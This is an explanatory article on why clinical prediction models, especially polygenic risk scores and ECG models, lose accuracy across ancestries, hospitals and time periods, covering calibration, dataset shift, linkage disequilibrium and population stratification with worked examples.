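# Why clinical prediction models fail in new populations: polygenic scores and ECG models across ancestries, hospitals and time zones

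## What is a clinical prediction model, and what can change when it moves to a new population?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or program that turns a patient's data into a probability or score for a disease or outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later, such as a stroke in the next ten years. Doctors use both to decide whom to refer, test or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for such models, lists the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures among the well-known ones, and notes that researchers publish thousands of new models every year.

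Researchers build a clinical prediction model from data on one group of people, the development cohort, and doctors then use it on another, the target population. The two groups are seldom alike. The model often ranks patients less well in the target population, or predicts risks that are too high or too low, but sometimes it performs almost as well as before. Transportability is how far a model keeps its performance in a population different from the one it was built in. Researchers assess it through external validation, which means testing the finished model on people, places or periods that were not used to develop it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this means applying the model exactly as it stands, without refitting it to the new data.

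Most older models are regression equations. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the patient's measurements, the b's are weights estimated from the development cohort, and the intercept a sets the general level of risk. Polygenic scores keep this additive form and apply it to DNA. Most recent models of the electrocardiogram (ECG) abandon it.

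### Polygenic scores and ECG models

At many places in the genome people differ by a single DNA letter, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version, or allele. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests each of many such variants for association with a trait and estimates how much the trait changes per copy. A polygenic score adds these effects up:

PGSᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ = Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ

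Here xᵢⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant j that person i carries, and βⱼ is that variant's weight. Someone with 2, 0 and 1 copies of three variants with weights 0.12, 0.30 and −0.05 scores 0.24 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.19. Real scores may use millions of variants. When the trait is a disease, geneticists usually call the score a polygenic risk score.

The weights are harder to estimate than the formula suggests, because nearby variants tend to be inherited together. This correlation, known as linkage disequilibrium, means that one variant that matters can produce associations across a whole stretch of DNA in a GWAS, so adding all the raw estimates would count the same signal many times. *An introduction to polygenic scores* (Klinkhammer, Mayr and Maj, 2026) describes several solutions. The simplest, clumping and thresholding, keeps variants with a small enough p-value and discards those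 that correlate too strongly with one already in the score. Bayesian methods such as LDpred generally keep all the variants but adjust their weights, using the correlation pattern from a reference panel. Researchers with a large enough biobank can also fit all the variants jointly. All these methods rely on the correlation pattern of a particular population, which is one reason accuracy falls in people of other ancestries.

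A raw polygenic score of 0.19 has no meaning by itself. Klinkhammer and colleagues explain that users compare it with the distribution of scores in a reference population to find, for example, that a person is in the top tenth. To estimate the probability of disease, they must add the baseline risk and other predictors such as age and sex. A polygenic score therefore depends on a choice of population at least twice, once for estimating its weights and once for interpreting the result.

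An ECG model uses a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The standard recording lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, each a different electrical view of the same heartbeats. At 500 samples per second, a common rate, it contains 60,000 numbers. Some ECG models are simple rules. A long-standing rule for detecting a thickened left ventricle adds the depth of one wave in lead V1 to the height of another in lead V5 or V6 and flags the recording if the sum is at least 35 millimetres. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, trace automated if-then systems of this sort back to the 1960s and point out that their rigid logic made them poor at handling biological variation and noise.

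Newer ECG models are mostly neural networks, programs with many adjustable weights. Researchers train a network by giving it recordings with the right answers and adjusting the weights until its output comes close, without specifying which wave to measure. The right answer can come from a different test. For left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), a weak pumping of the heart, researchers pair each ECG with an imaging measurement of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a network that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, from ECGs in normal rhythm.

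### Measuring how well a model predicts

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers call the c-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, surgeons would consider even the women at the highest risk safe, but the AUROC would not change.

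Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. The crudest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed cases divided by the number predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk overall. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for those at low risk. A calibration plot, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk, shows errors that can cancel out in these summaries.

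A model can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. When researchers applied ADNEX, developed on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, to 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, the AUROC was an excellent 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Riley and colleagues built an example model with a different fault. It predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, and they developed it on 2,188 patients and tested it on 38,642 others. Its O:E ratio was 1.01, close to perfect, but its calibration slope was 0.72, and it overestimated mortality above a predicted risk of about 20%.

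For continuous traits such as height, polygenic-score studies report R² instead, usually the squared correlation between score and trait, which can be read as the share of the trait's variance that the score accounts for. Klinkhammer and colleagues note that R² measures association, not calibration, and that it cannot exceed the trait's heritability from common variants, which is typically modest. For diseases, many papers give an odds ratio per standard deviation, the factor by which the odds of disease rise with each standard-deviation increase in the score.

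Using a predicted risk to make a decision requires a cut-off, and several measures describe how well the model performs at that cut-off. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the proportion of unflagged people who do not. With a cut-off at 10% risk, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and left 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours unflagged, a specificity of 64%. It flagged 578 women in all, so the PPV was 414/578, or 72%.

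That high PPV owes a good deal to the fact that nearly half the women in the study had cancer. The dependence is plain arithmetic. Take a test with 85% sensitivity and 84% specificity and give it to 100,000 people, first where 8% have the disease and then where 0.3% do:

| | 8% have the disease | 0.3% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 8,000 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 6,800 | 255 |
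| Flagged, without the disease | 14,720 | 15,952 |
| Positive predictive value | 31.6% | 1.6% |

About one flagged person in three has the disease in one setting and about one in 64 in the other, although the test is identical in both columns. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.85/0.16 or about 5.3, whatever the odds were beforehand. If the disease is rare enough, the odds are still low after a positive result.

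### Dataset shift

A change in how common the disease is turns out to be one member of a family. Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution, P(X,Y), factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Dataset shift is any difference in this joint distribution between the development data and the target population. Papers use the narrower terms differently. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, use them only when one factor changes and the other stays fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* does not require the other factor to stay fixed, because several things tend to change together in real data. However, cases in which only one factor changes are much easier to reason about.

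Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), as when researchers develop a model in adults and doctors use it on children. If the same measurements still imply the same risk, so that P(Y|X) is unchanged, a model that captured the relation correctly remains correct. But a straight line fitted to a curve may predict well over the adult range but badly outside it. Dockès and colleagues conclude that flexible models often withstand covariate shift better than simple ones, contrary to a common intuition. Even a correct model's AUROC can drop if the new patients resemble one another more. That P(Y|X) stays the same is an assumption, and matching patients on measured characteristics does not guarantee it. *A Unified Framework* cites a comparison of people referred to sleep clinics with members of the general population who matched them on everything measured. Prediction still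 did not work equally well in both groups, because doctors refer patients partly for reasons that nobody records.

Prior probability shift, or label shift, occurs when the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes but the way the disease presents, P(X|Y), does not. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other hospitals. If only P(Y) changes, Bayes' rule gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the disease's odds in the new population to its odds in the old one. Between the two columns of the table above, that ratio is about 0.035, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% in the first setting has a risk of about 1.5% in the second. Everyone's odds shrink by the same factor, so the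 ranking of patients and the AUROC do not change.

A change in disease frequency alone would not alter a model's discrimination, sensitivity or specificity. In the ovarian study, every model discriminated better at the specialist centres than elsewhere, so more than the frequency of cancer must have differed. *A Unified Framework* illustrates prior probability shift with a rule for deep vein thrombosis that had lower sensitivity and specificity when it moved from hospital to primary care. The patients with thrombosis, or those without it, must therefore also have differed between the two settings.

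The most troublesome change is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report in the same 2023 paper that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had become riskier according to their inputs, but those with the same inputs were less likely to die than before, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so it did not reveal the change.

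Sometimes the patients are the same and only the measurement differs. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on body mass index measured by clinic staff, then used where patients report their own height and weight. Measuring inputs under a stricter protocol than in the development data can also make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to data with the old errors. The definition of the outcome can change too. When the definition of sepsis changed from Sepsis-2, which relied on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which relies on failing organs, a different set of patients counted as cases.

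Finally, selection concerns who gets into the data. In 2017, competitors for a million-dollar prize built models to predict a lung cancer diagnosis from a CT scan. Dockès and colleagues doubt that the winning model would have been ready for hospital use, because the people scanned had to be smokers without a recent illness such as pneumonia, and a model could mistake features of another disease for cancer. The harm from selection depends on what it is based on. In their simulation, a scan's brightness was the sum of tumour volume, the dose of contrast agent and noise. Discarding scans based on their brightness changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Leaving out patients who received a low dose is worse, because a given brightness corresponds to a smaller tumour among the high-dose patients who remain. A model trained on them will therefore underestimate tumour volume in everybody else.

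Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several of these changes occur together more often than one occurs alone, and that the statistical pattern is not enough to identify the cause. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital where the distribution of the inputs differs. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones. That barely helps here because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements themselves need correcting.

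They also distinguish between predicting a disease from its causes, as polygenic scores do, and predicting it from its effects, as diagnostic ECG models do. A weak heart alters the ECG, so it is plausible that LVSD looks much the same on the trace whether it is common or rare, and that the simple correction of the odds is enough. Genes precede disease, so if two populations had identical genotypes but one had twice as much diabetes, the difference would have to come from something else, such as diet or age, and P(Y|X) would have to differ.

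### What a homogeneous cohort leaves out

Clinical researchers often prefer uniform groups of participants, because less variation makes for sharper statistical tests. Dockès and colleagues argue that for prediction this is the wrong preference, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an outcome depends on a predictor X and on a background factor Z, which may also alter the effect of X:

Y = a + bX + cZ + dXZ

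If Z has the same value z₀ for everyone in the development cohort, this becomes

Y = (a + cz₀) + (b + dz₀)X

The data determine only the two sums in brackets, and no analysis can recover c or d from those sums. The model may fit well and pass every test on held-out members of the same cohort, even though its intercept and weight both depend on z₀. Where Z takes another value z₁, the intercept is off by c(z₁ − z₀) and the weight by d(z₁ − z₀).

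The effect of a factor that varies only slightly is also hard to estimate, because precision depends on the number of people times the variance of the factor. For a group that makes up 1% of the cohort, that variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an even split. Researchers would therefore need about 25 times as many participants to estimate the group's effect equally well. If the cohort has no members of the group, reweighting fails too. Dockès and colleagues point out that no set of weights can make a heart-failure dataset of only men represent women.

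The hidden factor can also change what a predictor means. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, with a prescription for donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, among its inputs. If the model is trained in a clinic that reserves the drug for patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near, and the model gives it a large weight. In a clinic that prescribes early, a patient with the same prescription may have only mild disease, and the model will then overstate their risk. The prescribing policy is not one of the model's inputs and does not vary within either clinic, so a larger sample from the first clinic would make the weight more precise without correcting it for the second.

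Testing a model in a second cohort may not reveal the gap either. If people with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be missing from independent studies as well. UK Biobank, which is very often used both to build and to test models, recruited people aged 40 to 69, and its participants are mostly of European ancestry.

### Genetic ancestry, race and ethnicity

Studies of transportability group people using labels that do not all measure the same thing. Cromer, Cobran and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations*, describe race and ethnicity as social categories without a basis in biology. Race is usually based on physical appearance or self-identification, and ethnicity on shared traditions, national origin and language. Both change over time and between countries, so the same person may be classified differently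 in different places. In health data, they are mostly proxies for other factors, such as living conditions, access to care and exposure to racism.

Genetic ancestry is the lineage of a person's DNA. Researchers often report it in continental groups such as "European" or "African", but ancestry is continuous, and many people of mixed descent fit none of these groups. Expert guidance therefore now favours genetic similarity, a continuous measure of how much DNA variation people share. Geneticists commonly compute it from principal components, the few axes along which the genotypes in a sample differ most. A person's genetic distance from a GWAS is how far their genotype lies from the centre of the GWAS sample on those axes. This measure still depends on the reference data, and Cromer and colleagues note that these data often poorly represent East Africans and people of mixed ancestry in the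 Americas.

The two kinds of label suggest different explanations when a model does worse in one group. Lower accuracy at a greater genetic distance may come from the DNA itself, for example from a different pattern of linkage disequilibrium. If an ECG model does worse in patients listed as Black in hospital records, the cause may be differences in illness, treatment or referral between social groups. The labels overlap enough to be mistaken for each other, and social circumstances can also distort a genetic comparison. Cromer and colleagues observe that type 2 diabetes may go undiagnosed more often in marginalised groups. Some people whom a polygenic score correctly places at high risk would then count as errors because they had not been tested.

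## Why do polygenic scores lose accuracy in other ancestries?

Most of the variants in a polygenic score don't affect the trait themselves. They are markers, which people tend to inherit along with a causal variant that does affect it. The two tend to be inherited together because chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA when egg and sperm cells form, and the variants between two exchange sites tend to stay together as a block (Patel and Khera, 2022, *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*).

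Clumping keeps the variant with the strongest association in a block, but that variant may not be the causal one. The genotyping array may not measure the causal variant, or a close neighbour may have a slightly stronger association by chance. This has little effect on accuracy in the population that the GWAS sampled, because a marker that nearly always accompanies the causal variant predicts nearly as well. But populations with different histories have different blocks, so the same marker may accompany the causal variant much less often.

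GWAS usually sample European populations. According to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, a review of several databases, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all GWAS participants as of mid-2025. Other counts vary with the date and method, but all show a large European majority. Patel and Khera put the share at about 80% in 2022, while the GWAS Diversity Monitor, an online tally by the University of Oxford, stood at 89.31% in March 2020 and later at 95.67%.

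*Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* reports that the median number of ancestry categories per study nearly tripled in four years in GWAS of coronary artery disease, stroke and heart failure. But a study can gain a category by adding a small group of participants, so the European share may not have fallen much.

### One causal variant and its marker

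The effect on a score is easiest to see with a single causal variant. Let p be the frequency of one of its alleles and β the effect of each copy on the trait. In a population that mates at random, the number of copies a person carries has variance 2p(1−p). The causal variant therefore accounts for 2p(1−p)β² of the trait's variance. A marker whose correlation with it is r captures a fraction r² of that:

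variance explained by the marker = r² × 2p(1−p) × β²

Suppose the marker follows the causal variant closely in the GWAS population, where the causal allele is common, and loosely in the target population, where it is rare:

| | GWAS population | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| r² between marker and causal variant | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Frequency p of the causal allele | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2p(1−p) | 0.42 | 0.095 |
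| r² × 2p(1−p) | 0.378 | 0.038 |

The marker explains about a tenth as much variance in the target population, although β is identical in both columns. If each copy raised the trait by 0.2 standard deviations, the marker would explain 1.5% of the variance in one population and 0.15% in the other. Weaker linkage disequilibrium reduces the variance explained by a factor of 2.25, and the lower frequency by a further factor of 4.4.

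The marker's weight will also be wrong. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (Aw, Mandla and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a marker's apparent effect. When the marker and causal variant are equally common, it reduces to rβ. In the example, that is 0.95β in the GWAS population and 0.63β in the target, so a score that keeps the original weight overstates the effect of each copy by half. With one marker, this would not change R², which ignores the scale of the predictions. But in a score with thousands of markers, each weight is off by a different factor, and markers that are no longer correlated with a causal variant add noise. The correlation between a marker and its causal variant can also change sign, in which case the marker shifts the prediction in the wrong direction.

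Some variants are more common in the target population than in Europeans, and these can limit a score's loss of accuracy. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant with an unusually large effect on LDL cholesterol, 0.49 standard deviations per copy, and a frequency of 3% in Europeans but 16% in Africans. When a European-derived LDL score included this variant, its accuracy in people of African ancestry was 40% of its accuracy in Europeans. Without the variant, that figure fell to 16%. Removing it made hardly any difference in South Asians, in whom the variant is almost as rare as in Europeans.

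On average, though, the change lowers accuracy in the target population, because of how a GWAS selects variants. Its power to detect a variant depends on β² × 2p(1−p), so among variants with equal effects it more readily detects those that are common in its own sample. Many of these are less common elsewhere. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured heterozygosity, the proportion of people who carry two different alleles at a site, across the variants in their scores. When heterozygosity is low, a score varies little between people. For height, heterozygosity declined steadily with genetic distance from the GWAS sample, and they consider this decline a major reason for the loss of accuracy.

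### Missing variants and inflated weights

A variant that is very rare or absent in the GWAS sample will not enter the score. For example, some mutations that disable the gene PCSK9 lower cholesterol and protect against heart disease. The review *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* gives their combined frequency as 2% in African Americans and below 0.1% in European Americans. Since power depends on 2p(1−p) times the number of participants, a European GWAS would need at least about 20 times as many people to detect them equally well. A score without these mutations misses the lower risk of African Americans who carry them, and more accurate weights for the variants it does include would not fix this.

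Weights can be wrong even for variants present in both populations. Researchers usually select variants and estimate their effects in the same sample, which favours variants whose effects happen to be overestimated in that sample, a bias called the winner's curse. Wang, Lin and colleagues included variants with a p-value below 1 in 100,000, which requires an estimate at least 4.4 standard errors from zero. A variant whose true effect is three standard errors from zero can enter such a score only if chance inflates its estimate by nearly half.

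The inflated part of a weight only adds error to a score, even for new people from the GWAS population. It adds more error in another population if the variants with the most inflated weights are more common there. Wang, Lin and colleagues think this happens with white blood cell counts, for which scores lose almost all their accuracy at a short genetic distance from the GWAS sample. For lymphocytes, one type of white blood cell, the variants with the largest estimated effects became more common with distance, so the scores varied more between people without predicting any better.

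When the researchers re-estimated the effects in people relatively close to the GWAS sample, 31.7% of the lymphocyte variants changed sign, compared with 9.6% of those for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability. Some sign changes are expected because the second sample was only about a ninth the size of the first, but that applies to both traits. The researchers hypothesize that infections have put different pressures on the immune system in different places and periods, so the relevant variants changed quickly, but they say this needs further testing.

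### How much linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency explain

All these mechanisms lower accuracy, so a measured loss does not reveal which of them is responsible. The 2020 study by Wang, Guo and colleagues tried to separate them. Writing R₁² for a score's accuracy in the GWAS population and R₂² for its accuracy in the target population, they derived an approximate formula for relative accuracy:

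R₂² / R₁² ≈ (ρ² × h₂² / h₁²) × L

Here ρ is the correlation between the causal effects in the two populations, and h₁² and h₂² are the trait's heritabilities, the shares of its variance due to genetic differences. Heritability affects R² because R² is the share of the trait's total variance that the score explains. If diets or incomes vary more in the target population, the same genetic differences account for a smaller share of the variance, and R² falls even if every weight is right.

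The factor L contains everything to do with linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency:

L = [ Σₖ √(H₂ₖ/H₁ₖ) Σⱼ r₁ⱼₖ r₂ⱼₖ / Σₖ Σⱼ r₁ⱼₖ² ]² × Var(PGS₁) / Var(PGS₂)

The index k runs over the markers and j over the causal variants, H is p(1−p) at a marker, and r is the correlation between marker and causal variant in each population. The product r₁r₂ is large only if the marker is strongly correlated with the causal variant in both populations, with the same sign. With one marker and one causal variant, the frequencies cancel and L becomes r₂²/r₁². A marker with an r² of 0.8 in the first population and 0.6 in the second therefore loses a quarter of its accuracy.

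With the numbers in the table above, L would be 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, rather than a tenth. This is because the table keeps the effect per copy fixed, while the theory assumes that every causal variant explains the same amount of variance whatever its frequency, so a rarer variant has a larger effect per copy. Natural selection tends to produce this pattern by keeping harmful variants rare, but probably more weakly than the theory assumes. When Wang, Guo and colleagues simulated weaker selection, the version of their formula that they use on real data underestimated relative accuracy in African ancestry by 8.5 percentage points on average.

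They first tested the theory on simulated traits, using the real genotypes of UK Biobank participants. Each trait had between 1,000 and 10,000 causal variants, with perfectly correlated effects and the same heritability in all groups. They ran a GWAS on 313,284 people of European ancestry and left out the causal variants, so the scores had to rely on markers. Relative accuracy averaged about 91% in South Asians, 77% in East Asians and 46% in people of African ancestry. More than half the accuracy can therefore be lost even when the causal variants act the same way in every group. Treating the markers as if they were the causal variants overestimated relative accuracy in people of African ancestry about twofold, so most of the loss in that group came from differences in linkage disequilibrium between markers and causal variants rather than differences in marker frequencies.

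In the simulations, increasing the size of the European GWAS from 100,000 to 300,000 participants improved the scores in every group by about the same proportion, so relative accuracy did not change.

The causal variants for real traits are mostly unknown, so Wang, Guo and colleagues treated every variant close to a marker and well correlated with it as a candidate and averaged over the candidates. They then compared the loss predicted from L with the observed loss. For example, if L alone implied a relative accuracy of 46% and the observed figure were 24%, linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency would explain 54/76 of the loss, or 71%. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, they put this share at 70 to 80% in African ancestry. Across traits with a clear loss of accuracy, the share averaged 86% in African ancestry, 57% in East Asian ancestry and 37% in South Asian ancestry.

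The estimates for single diseases are imprecise. For type 2 diabetes in African ancestry, the estimate is 82%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The analysis covers only variants with a frequency above 1% in all four groups, so it leaves out variants like those in PCSK9. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, where their environments were probably more alike than those of people on different continents. Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may make differences in causal effects look less important than they would be in a comparison between countries.

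### Do causal variants have the same effects in all ancestries?

The part of the loss that L does not explain could come from differences in causal effects, possibly because of gene-environment interaction. Suppose a variant raises blood pressure by 0.2 units per copy in people who eat a lot of salt and has no effect in anyone else. Its average effect is 0.16 in a population where 80% eat a salty diet and 0.04 where 20% do. Diet is the background factor Z in the equation for a homogeneous cohort. A GWAS in the first population would estimate the effect as 0.16, with no indication that it depends on salt. Variants elsewhere in the genome can modify an effect in the same way, which geneticists call gene-gene interaction.

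Comparisons between populations have often found substantial differences in causal effects. In *Causal effects on complex traits are similar for common variants*, Hou, Ding and colleagues (2023) estimated an average correlation of 0.50 between causal effects in people of African and European ancestry in UK Biobank, across 26 traits. The average was 0.85 between East Asians in a Japanese biobank and Europeans in UK Biobank, across 31 traits. If the 0.50 estimate were taken at face value, ρ² would be 0.25, and differences in causal effects alone would reduce a European score's accuracy by three-quarters in people of African ancestry.

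*Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* reports that genetic effects in East Asians and Europeans agree less well at positions in the genome that have changed little during mammalian evolution, which usually means that those positions do something important. Shi, Gazal and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *Population-specific causal disease effect sizes in functionally important regions impacted by selection*. There is also some direct evidence that the environment plays a role. In *An approach to identify gene-environment interactions and reveal new biological insight*, a study of blood fats, the correlation of effects between populations was a median of 24.4% lower for variants that interact with an environmental factor or act through one.

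Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence about causal effects than they look, because a GWAS estimates how strongly a marker is associated with a trait, which can differ from the effect of the causal variant. *Similarity and diversity of genetic architecture for complex traits* gives an average correlation of 0.61 between East Asian and European effect estimates for variants associated with a trait in both populations, and about 0.3 for variants associated in only one. Differences in linkage disequilibrium between the populations would lower both correlations even if all the causal effects were equal. Requiring an association in both populations also favours variants whose estimates agree, which would raise the 0.61.

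Hou and colleagues show how easily such a difference can arise. Take two causal variants in the same block, each with an effect of 0.10 in standardised units. A GWAS that tests them one at a time attributes part of the second variant's effect to the first, giving an estimate of 0.10 + 0.10r, where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.6 in one ancestry and 0.1 in another, the estimates are 0.16 and 0.11. In simulations with identical causal effects, tests for differences between ancestries gave more false positives in regions with more causal variants. In real data, much of the apparent difference between ancestries came from a single region with several strong causal variants affecting red blood cells.

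Trait definitions can differ too. Hou and colleagues mention major depression, for which the correlation between Europeans and East Asians is low, possibly because doctors apply different diagnostic criteria.

People of mixed ancestry allow a cleaner comparison because each person's DNA segments share one environment and one medical record, whatever their ancestry. An African American's genome contains African and European segments, inherited over roughly the past 5 to 15 generations, and software can identify the origin of each segment. Hou and colleagues compared the effects of variants on African and European segments in 53,001 people from two American projects and UK Biobank. Across 38 traits, the correlation between effects on the two kinds of segment was 0.95, with a 95% credible interval of 0.93 to 0.97. Estimates for single traits were often very uncertain, and only height had a correlation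 clearly below 1, at 0.94.

They interpret the contrast between 0.95 within people and 0.50 between populations as support for gene-environment interaction. The variants seem to have the same effect on either kind of segment, so something outside the segment would have to change that effect between populations.

Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*. A European segment has the European pattern of linkage disequilibrium even when the rest of the genome is African. If a European-derived score predicts less well from European segments in people of mostly African ancestry than it does in Europeans, differences in linkage disequilibrium cannot be the reason, and the cause must lie in the environment or elsewhere in the genome. They built scores from 343,047 white British participants in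 UK Biobank and applied them to 8,003 others whose ancestry was on average 84% African. They then measured how much the trait rose per unit of the score, separately for European and African segments.

On European segments, the rise was 0.98 ± 0.07 times that in British participants across 53 traits, and this ratio did not fall as the African share of the genome increased. On African segments, the scores had only about a third of the predictive power. The loss therefore depended on the ancestry of the segment, not the person's overall ancestry, as expected if markers are the problem. Two measures of lung function showed weak signs of different effects, but no trait showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

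This result is hard to reconcile with a correlation near 0.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that the older methods are sensitive to how they scale and centre the genotypes. Dividing each genotype by its standard deviation, a common step, rescales the effects differently in each population. In their own simulations, failing to centre the genotypes by ancestry produced spurious differences in effect. They also mention natural selection as a possible cause of bias in some methods, but they do not resolve the disagreement. Weakly correlated effects could also produce a ratio of 1 if they happened to be larger on average in African ancestry, but the same coincidence would have to occur across dozens of unrelated traits.

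Aw and colleagues object that average effects can be similar even when effects differ greatly between individuals. A variant might have an effect of 0.10 in someone of entirely European ancestry and 0.02 in someone of entirely African ancestry. In people of mixed ancestry, the effect would fall between these values in proportion to their overall ancestry. To compare segments, researchers average the effect over everyone with an African segment at that position and over everyone with a European one. These two groups differ little in overall ancestry. If the first group averages 80% African ancestry and the second 77%, their average effects are 0.036 and 0.038, despite the fivefold difference between the extremes. Using real genomes, Aw and colleagues found that a true correlation of only 0.2 between effects in the two ancestries would still produce a correlation of at least 0.989 between average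 effects for the two kinds of segment.

Hou and colleagues' figure of 0.95 is therefore compatible with effects that differ considerably between populations, as they believe. The objection is weaker against the comparison by Hu and colleagues, because effects that changed with overall ancestry would have weakened the prediction from European segments in people of mostly African descent. Their result is still an average, however. Effects vary with age, sex and social position among British participants, and they may vary in the same way among people of African ancestry without changing the ratio.

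There is good evidence that common causal variants have similar average effects on measured traits in people of African and European ancestry living in the United Kingdom. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, a small laboratory study of another pair of ancestries, found shared effects on gene activity in cells from people of mixed Latin American and European descent. It is unclear whether effects are also similar across countries. Hou and colleagues cite an American study that also looked at European segments and found different effects in African Americans and European Americans. Diets, medical care and definitions of disease differ more between countries than within one, and Hu and colleagues expect that effects may too.

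Results for African ancestry cannot be assumed to apply to other groups. In South Asian participants in UK Biobank, differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency explained only slightly more than a third of the loss of accuracy. Studies of mixed African and European genomes cannot show whether the rest comes from differences in causal effects or in heritability.

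## How does population stratification distort a polygenic score?

The markers discussed so far are associated with a trait because a causal variant lies close by. A variant can also be associated with a trait when there is nothing causal near it, if the GWAS sample contains people of different ancestries who also differ in the trait for some other reason, such as diet or schooling. Geneticists call this population stratification. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) uses the classic example of skill with chopsticks. People differ in this skill mainly because of the culture they grew up in, but a worldwide GWAS would link it to many variants that happen to be more or less common in East Asia than elsewhere.

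A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of a GWAS sample comes from the north of a country and half from the south. Northerners had better food as children and are half a standard deviation taller on average. One allele has no effect on height, but its frequency is 60% in the north and 40% in the south, so northerners carry 1.2 copies on average and southerners 0.8. A GWAS estimates the effect of each copy as the covariance of copies and height divided by the variance of copies:

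apparent effect = (¼ × 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.48 + ¼ × 0.4²) = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.10

Here 0.4 is the difference between the groups in average copies, 0.5 is the difference in height, and 0.48 is the variance of copies within each group. The factor ¼ appears because the groups are equally large. Each copy seems to add a tenth of a standard deviation, or more than half a centimetre, although within each group carriers are no taller than non-carriers.

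Frequencies rarely differ this much between neighbouring populations. If they are 51% and 49%, the apparent effect is only 0.01. In a GWAS of 250,000 people, that would give a p-value of about 0.0004. The usual threshold for declaring an association, called genome-wide significance, is far stricter at 5 in 100 million, but many scores also include variants with much weaker evidence than this threshold requires.

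### How small biases add up

Errors from stratification add up across a score, unlike random errors in the weights, which partly cancel out, because stratification always raises the weights of alleles that are more common in the taller group. The table shows the effect on a score made only of harmless variants like the last one, each with a weight of 0.01 and a difference of 0.04 between the groups in the average number of copies.

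| Number of variants | Difference in mean score | Standard deviation of the score within a group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 1.8 |

The difference in means grows in proportion to the number of variants, but the spread within a group grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 variants, the score reproduces most of the height difference that diet caused. Real scores also contain variants with genuine effects, which increase the spread and make the shift less extreme relative to it.

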